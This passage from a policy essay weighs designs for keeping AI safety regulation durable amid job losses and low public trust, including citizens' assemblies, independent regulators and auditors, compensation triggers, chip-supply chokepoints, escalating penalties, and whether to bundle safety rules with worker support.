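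The effect may also need particular conditions. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the 2010 result with a different method but found no similar effect in a task where people's earnings did not depend on others' effort. In *Inherited Institutions*, players who inherited a rule that an earlier group had voted for did not cooperate more because of the vote. Likewise, an AI law's popularity in 2026 might not make engineers hired in 2032 more likely to comply with it. *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2020) found that buying votes or excluding voters reduced compliance about as much as abolishing the vote.

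Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from a program in Indonesia that paid for roads, water systems and similar projects. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 villages to choose their proposals either at meetings attended mostly by local leaders and representatives or by a direct vote open to all adults. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen only by women.

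The plebiscites did not change the general type of project that villages chose, but they raised the share of people who said the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points and satisfaction with the whole program by 13 points. People also considered the choice fairer. About 84 percent planned to contribute labor to the project, compared with 70 percent in villages where meetings had made the choice.

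These were plans, and Olken did not study the construction phase. Villagers also became slightly less likely to say they would give money. Participation improved their opinion of the program but did not change their approval of the village head or Indonesia's president, which may be the most useful result for AI rules. It suggests that a well-designed AI program could keep public support under an unpopular government but would not restore trust in the government itself.

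### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Few voters could judge a rule about testing models for biological risks from a ballot paper alone. A citizens' assembly gives a small group, chosen partly at random, time to learn about an issue and discuss it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss technical university held over two weekends in November 2025. The organizers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 survey responses. They selected 40 participants from the 177 who volunteered, balancing age, sex, education and politics as well as they could.

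The 40 agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and help for people who have to change careers. In the survey, 57 percent trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly and 42 percent trusted the Swiss authorities, but only 10 percent trusted technology companies. A government might therefore gain more acceptance for its rules if it let a university run the discussion. However, only about a tenth of those invited answered the survey, so the trust figures may not represent the region.

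Convening an assembly can backfire if the government adopts none of its advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 Belgians to read about an imaginary assembly on transport. Compared with an ordinary government decision, political support was higher when the government adopted all the assembly's advice and lower when it adopted none. Governments often adopt only some recommendations. In an OECD review of 55 assemblies that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite, about four in ten had all their recommendations implemented and one in ten had none.

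An assembly's approval may not make people obey, either. *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) describes an April 2020 experiment in which 2,088 Americans and Britons read about a longer lockdown. Those who read that a citizens' assembly had been involved were no more willing to comply than others, and people who distrusted such assemblies could become less willing. One possible reason is that stopping to consult the public makes an emergency seem less serious. Regulators can wait for a few weekends of discussion before setting ordinary AI rules, but not before ordering the withdrawal of a model that is attacking computer networks.

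People may object that a 40-person assembly leaves everyone else out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, suggest using AI to let many thousands of people deliberate, with language models summarizing contributions, translating them and keeping discussions civil. They acknowledge that such summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. In a debate about AI itself, people who distrust AI companies may also not accept one of their products as neutral in this role. A simpler approach is to ask assemblies for advice on a few questions, with the government promising beforehand to respond to each point within a fixed time. Ireland may be able to try this, since a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

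### Independent regulators and outside auditors

If voters distrust politicians more than experts, as American polls on AI suggest, legislators could hand enforcement to a regulator whose leaders serve fixed terms and which has its own income and technical staff. Elected politicians would still set the goals of the rules, but the regulator would decide which developers to investigate and which models had failed a test. Ministers could not interfere on behalf of a company because it had promised to build a data center, for example.

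Legal independence offers limited protection against a determined government. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank so that Congress cannot withhold funding through the yearly budget. But in February 2025 its acting director ordered staff to stop most of their work and declined to request more money. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. A New York governor could likewise appoint someone to close the state's new AI office, even though developers will fund the office.

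The industry may also capture the regulator, which then serves the companies it oversees. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in capturing regulators. Companies have more to gain from bending a rule when it blocks a hundred-billion-dollar investment. Staff who move between regulators and developers increase the risk of capture. Waiting periods between these jobs would reduce that risk but make hiring harder.

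Independence from voters can also weaken an AI regulator's legitimacy. People may blame the regulator for their hardship, as they blamed the EU after the bailouts, and resent that they can't vote it out. At regular public hearings in the legislature, their representatives could question the regulator, and it could explain that it has no authority over layoffs.

In 2025, California considered a bill, SB 813, that would have let the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and audit AI developers. Developers that met the standards would have been protected from lawsuits over harm people caused with their models. Supporters argued that small private organizations could keep up with the technology better than a government department, but the bill stalled in committee.

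The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht, compares these private auditors to the credit rating agencies that gave risky loans high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It also argues that the bill's scheme would work best if legislators left liability law unclear, because a developer would volunteer for audits only if it feared unpredictable lawsuits. The auditors could not stop a dangerous release, and the threat of being sued afterwards might not deter executives who believe their next model will transform the world. Officials with less to do would also gradually lose the expertise they needed to take over in an emergency.

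Those arguments are strong against replacing a regulator with auditors but much weaker against giving a regulator auditors to use. Leicht accepts private oversight if the state builds up its own capacity too. The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors shows how to make such an arrangement work. Under the same design, AI developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign auditors at random, and its own staff would repeat some of the tests. An auditor would then have nothing to gain by pleasing a developer, though the two might still know each other well because there are few qualified auditors.

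### Compensation and shared gains

Compensating people whom AI harms could protect legitimacy at an earlier stage, by giving them less reason to blame the government. The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American program that offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit compared local job losses with changes in the president's share of the vote. Job losses hurt the president more when foreign competition caused them than when they had other causes. But between 2000 and 2004, the damage was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

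Areas whose workers won approval may have differed in other ways, such as having active unions that knew how to apply. Votes for a president are also closer to specific support than to diffuse support. And help does not seem to reduce every kind of anger. Jane Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) found that government compensation did little to weaken the link between exposure to automation and voting for the populist right. One explanation, from Jacobs's model, is that a payment can replace a wage but not the purpose or status that came with the job.

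AI companies have made much bigger proposals. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, recounts that in October 2025 Anthropic floated taxes on computing power, national investment funds and a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for automation. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a 32-hour week at full pay, a public wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance, and a tax on robots.

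The essay argues that the public is unlikely to accept such a bargain from the companies responsible for the disruption. It compares their plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not started. It argues that lasting social contracts have come out of conflict, as the New Deal did when strikes and popular movements were pressing Franklin Roosevelt for something more radical. Displaced workers would also probably demand more than the companies have in mind, such as bans on AI in some industries or a right to refuse automation at their workplace.

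One proposal is to adopt commitments that take effect only if measured job losses reach a set level. Companies would agree now to share profits and compensate workers, while the cost still looked remote, and nobody would have to settle whether mass unemployment is coming. The promise would be more credible than one a government made during a crisis, because the law would already exist.

Choosing a trigger would be difficult. The essay's guess is that a serious backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points, for example from 4 to 6 percent, and people blamed AI. But the economists in the survey it cites forecast only 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, with a larger effect on how many people looked for work at all. A trigger based on the unemployment rate might therefore barely activate while millions of people gave up on finding a job. A trigger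 based on the share of adults in work would count them, but it would also respond to an aging population or an ordinary recession. Requiring proof that AI was to blame would avoid false alarms but give companies a reason to dispute the figures.

Better measurement would help with all of this, and *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* recommends that AI companies contribute their data on how customers use their models. Government statisticians would need access to the data too, because a company that will owe money when the numbers look bad should not be the only one producing them.

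### Chokepoints

Governments can enforce rules through frontier developers or through their suppliers, which are even fewer. A handful of companies design the chips for the largest AI models, one Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features. A government could require chip sellers to report large buyers. It could also require data centers to report very large training runs and confirm that the customer had met its safety duties.

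A rule is more likely to hold if it depends on fewer companies' cooperation. Suppose a rule works only if every company it binds complies, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. With twelve developers, the chance of full compliance is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. With three suppliers, it is 0.95³, or 86 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. A regulator can also watch three companies much more closely than twelve.

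In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, in *The War on Drugs* (2009), found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions halved. The shutdown had these effects without anyone having to persuade users or dealers that the law was legitimate. But producers found new sources. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects had nearly disappeared within a year and a half.

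AI chips are far harder to replace than those chemicals, since a rival would need years to build the factories. Developers are more likely to get around the chokepoint by learning to train dangerous models with less computing power, and anyone can already run an open-weight model on much more modest hardware than it took to train. Chokepoints can give society time to prepare for dangerous models, but how much depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. As it does, a regulator would have to keep lowering its thresholds and supervising more companies, until supervising the chokepoint was not much easier than supervising everyone.

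Politics could also weaken chip supervision. The companies at a chokepoint are large employers and taxpayers, and their customers include most of the technology industry, so a government would be under pressure to lift restrictions on them during an economic slump. A US president can usually relax export controls without a vote in Congress. So although chokepoint rules protect well against widespread disobedience, they are at least as easy to withdraw as other rules.

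### Firm but narrow rules

A regulator can also preserve whatever goodwill it has by asking for little and punishing in steps. Under a responsive approach, the AI Office might answer a developer's first late report with a phone call, a second with a formal warning and a third with an outside audit at the developer's expense. It would then impose fines that grow with revenue, and finally limits on releasing new models. The research on American factories gives this approach some support, since it found that self-policing worked best alongside regular inspections and without crude threats.

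When trust is low and a regulator uses its discretion to telephone one company and fine another, people may suspect that politics explains the difference, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Favoritism would be easier to detect if the regulator published its scale of penalties in advance and gave a reason for each step it took. Penalties for some violations, such as hiding a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, should begin near the top of the scale, because the developer may never have a second chance to behave better.

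Rules on a fast-moving technology need regular revision, and a schedule lets companies and citizens know when they can argue for changes, such as a lower computing threshold. But legislators should distinguish between a review date and an expiry date. The 1994 American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date allows a law to end without a majority voting to repeal it. If the date fell in a deep recession, legislators might be too busy with the economy to renew an AI safety law.

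Narrow rules are the easiest to defend to a tired public. A law that binds a dozen companies and adds no noticeable cost for households gives few people a reason to protest, unlike France's carbon tax. But such a law can also cover too little. California's SB 53, for example, did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A better law would bind few companies but require them to report near misses as well as disasters. The companies would object to the extra paperwork, but they are a much smaller political constituency than the millions of drivers who paid France's tax.

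### Comparing the designs

| Design | Where it could break the chain from lost jobs to failed rules | Strength of the evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | Falling trust; companies' willingness to cooperate | Fairly good for attitudes, weak for compliance | Appeals that never change a decision |
| Votes and citizens' assemblies | Falling trust; loss of political backing | Randomized experiments with mixed results, none on companies | Ignored advice; a resentful minority |
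| Independent regulators and auditors | Loss of political backing; hidden violations | Strong for auditors in one trial, weaker for independence | Capture; a hostile government |
| Compensation | Blame for lost jobs; falling trust | Observational and conflicting | Late payments; losses that money cannot replace |
| Chokepoints | Widespread disobedience | Strong but short-lived effects in another field | More efficient training; a government that lifts the controls |
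| Responsive, narrow rules with scheduled review | Companies' disobedience; public resentment | Moderate, mostly observational | Weak maximum penalties; expiry in a bad year |

Chokepoints and well-run audits look the most dependable against the gravest dangers, because they would still work if most people thought badly of the government. But one change of policy can remove both, so a country that adopted only these technical measures would be well protected until voters elected a government that opposed them. Participation and compensation have less effect on what developers do now, but more on whether voters will still insist on supervising developers in five years.

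These designs can also conflict. An independent regulator that had to follow a citizens' assembly would lose much of its independence, and a generous right of appeal slows down a system of escalating penalties. The designs conflict least when the public helps decide aims, such as how much risk from new models is acceptable, and the regulator handles individual cases.

### Should safety rules come with help for workers?

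Politicians who want durable AI rules must decide whether to combine them with policies on jobs. The argument for a joint package is that far more people worry about their livelihoods than about rogue models. A trade union has little reason to lobby for incident reporting, but it might fight for a law that also paid for retraining. Suppose that in a legislature of 100, 40 members want safety rules and 35 want help for displaced workers, with 20 members in both groups. Neither bill can pass alone. A combined bill appeals to 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 members, enough to pass it if none of them dislikes the other half too much.

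Combining AI safety rules with support for workers could also make the rules seem fairer. Someone who has lost her job to AI may resent a government that has detailed plans for protecting computer networks but no plans for helping her. The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals covered both government oversight and support for workers, which suggests that its members thought the two belonged together.

One argument for keeping safety rules separate from welfare programs is that the parties disagree more about economic intervention. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Americans of both parties favor AI regulation in general, but more specific polling questions show that Democrats support intervening in the economy much more than Republicans do. State legislators divide similarly. Democrats' bills on AI and work mostly limit how employers may monitor workers or automate decisions about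 them, while Republicans' bills favor collecting data and planning for the workforce. Safety has so far avoided much of this division, as when attorneys general from both parties pursued OpenAI. If safety rules became part of a large welfare program, some of the 55 members in the example might drop out, and the next majority might repeal the whole package because it opposed the welfare half.

The two policies also need to change at different speeds. Nobody yet knows how many jobs AI will eliminate or whose, so a government should expect to rewrite its labor program several times. Safety testing needs steadier rules because developers plan their models and data centers years ahead. If one agency ran both, late benefit payments would damage the reputation of its model inspectors. Displaced workers would also press the agency to block useful systems because they save labor. That would make its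 safety findings less believable, since a developer could plausibly say the agency had rejected its model to protect jobs.

Funding could tie the policies together more subtly. If a public fund paid every adult $1,000 a year out of AI companies' profits, a safety rule that delayed a new model and cut those profits by 5 percent would cost each voter $50. People who had never thought about frontier testing would have a small but visible reason to want less of it, and companies would be sure to tell them so. A fund that drew on general taxes or invested across the whole economy would not give the public the same financial reason to hurry AI companies.

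Trade policy suggests a middle course and also its main danger. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, in the same law that gave President Kennedy power to cut tariffs, and the promise of help for workers made freer trade easier for unions to accept. In July 2022, Congress let the program stop taking new applicants, while the trade it had helped make acceptable continued. Worker protections in a bargain over AI could lapse in the same way, leaving workers with good reason to feel cheated by the rest of the bargain.

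Supporters could lower that risk by negotiating safety rules and help for workers together but passing them as separate laws, with separate agencies and budgets. Unions and safety groups could promise to support each other's bill. Opponents of one law would have no reason to repeal the other, and automatic triggers for the help would make it harder for legislators to neglect the workers once the safety law had passed. The drawback is that a legislator could vote for one bill and break her promise on the other. But a safety law that passes with a smaller majority and survives the next change of government is probably better than one that passes easily as part of a package and is later repealed with it.
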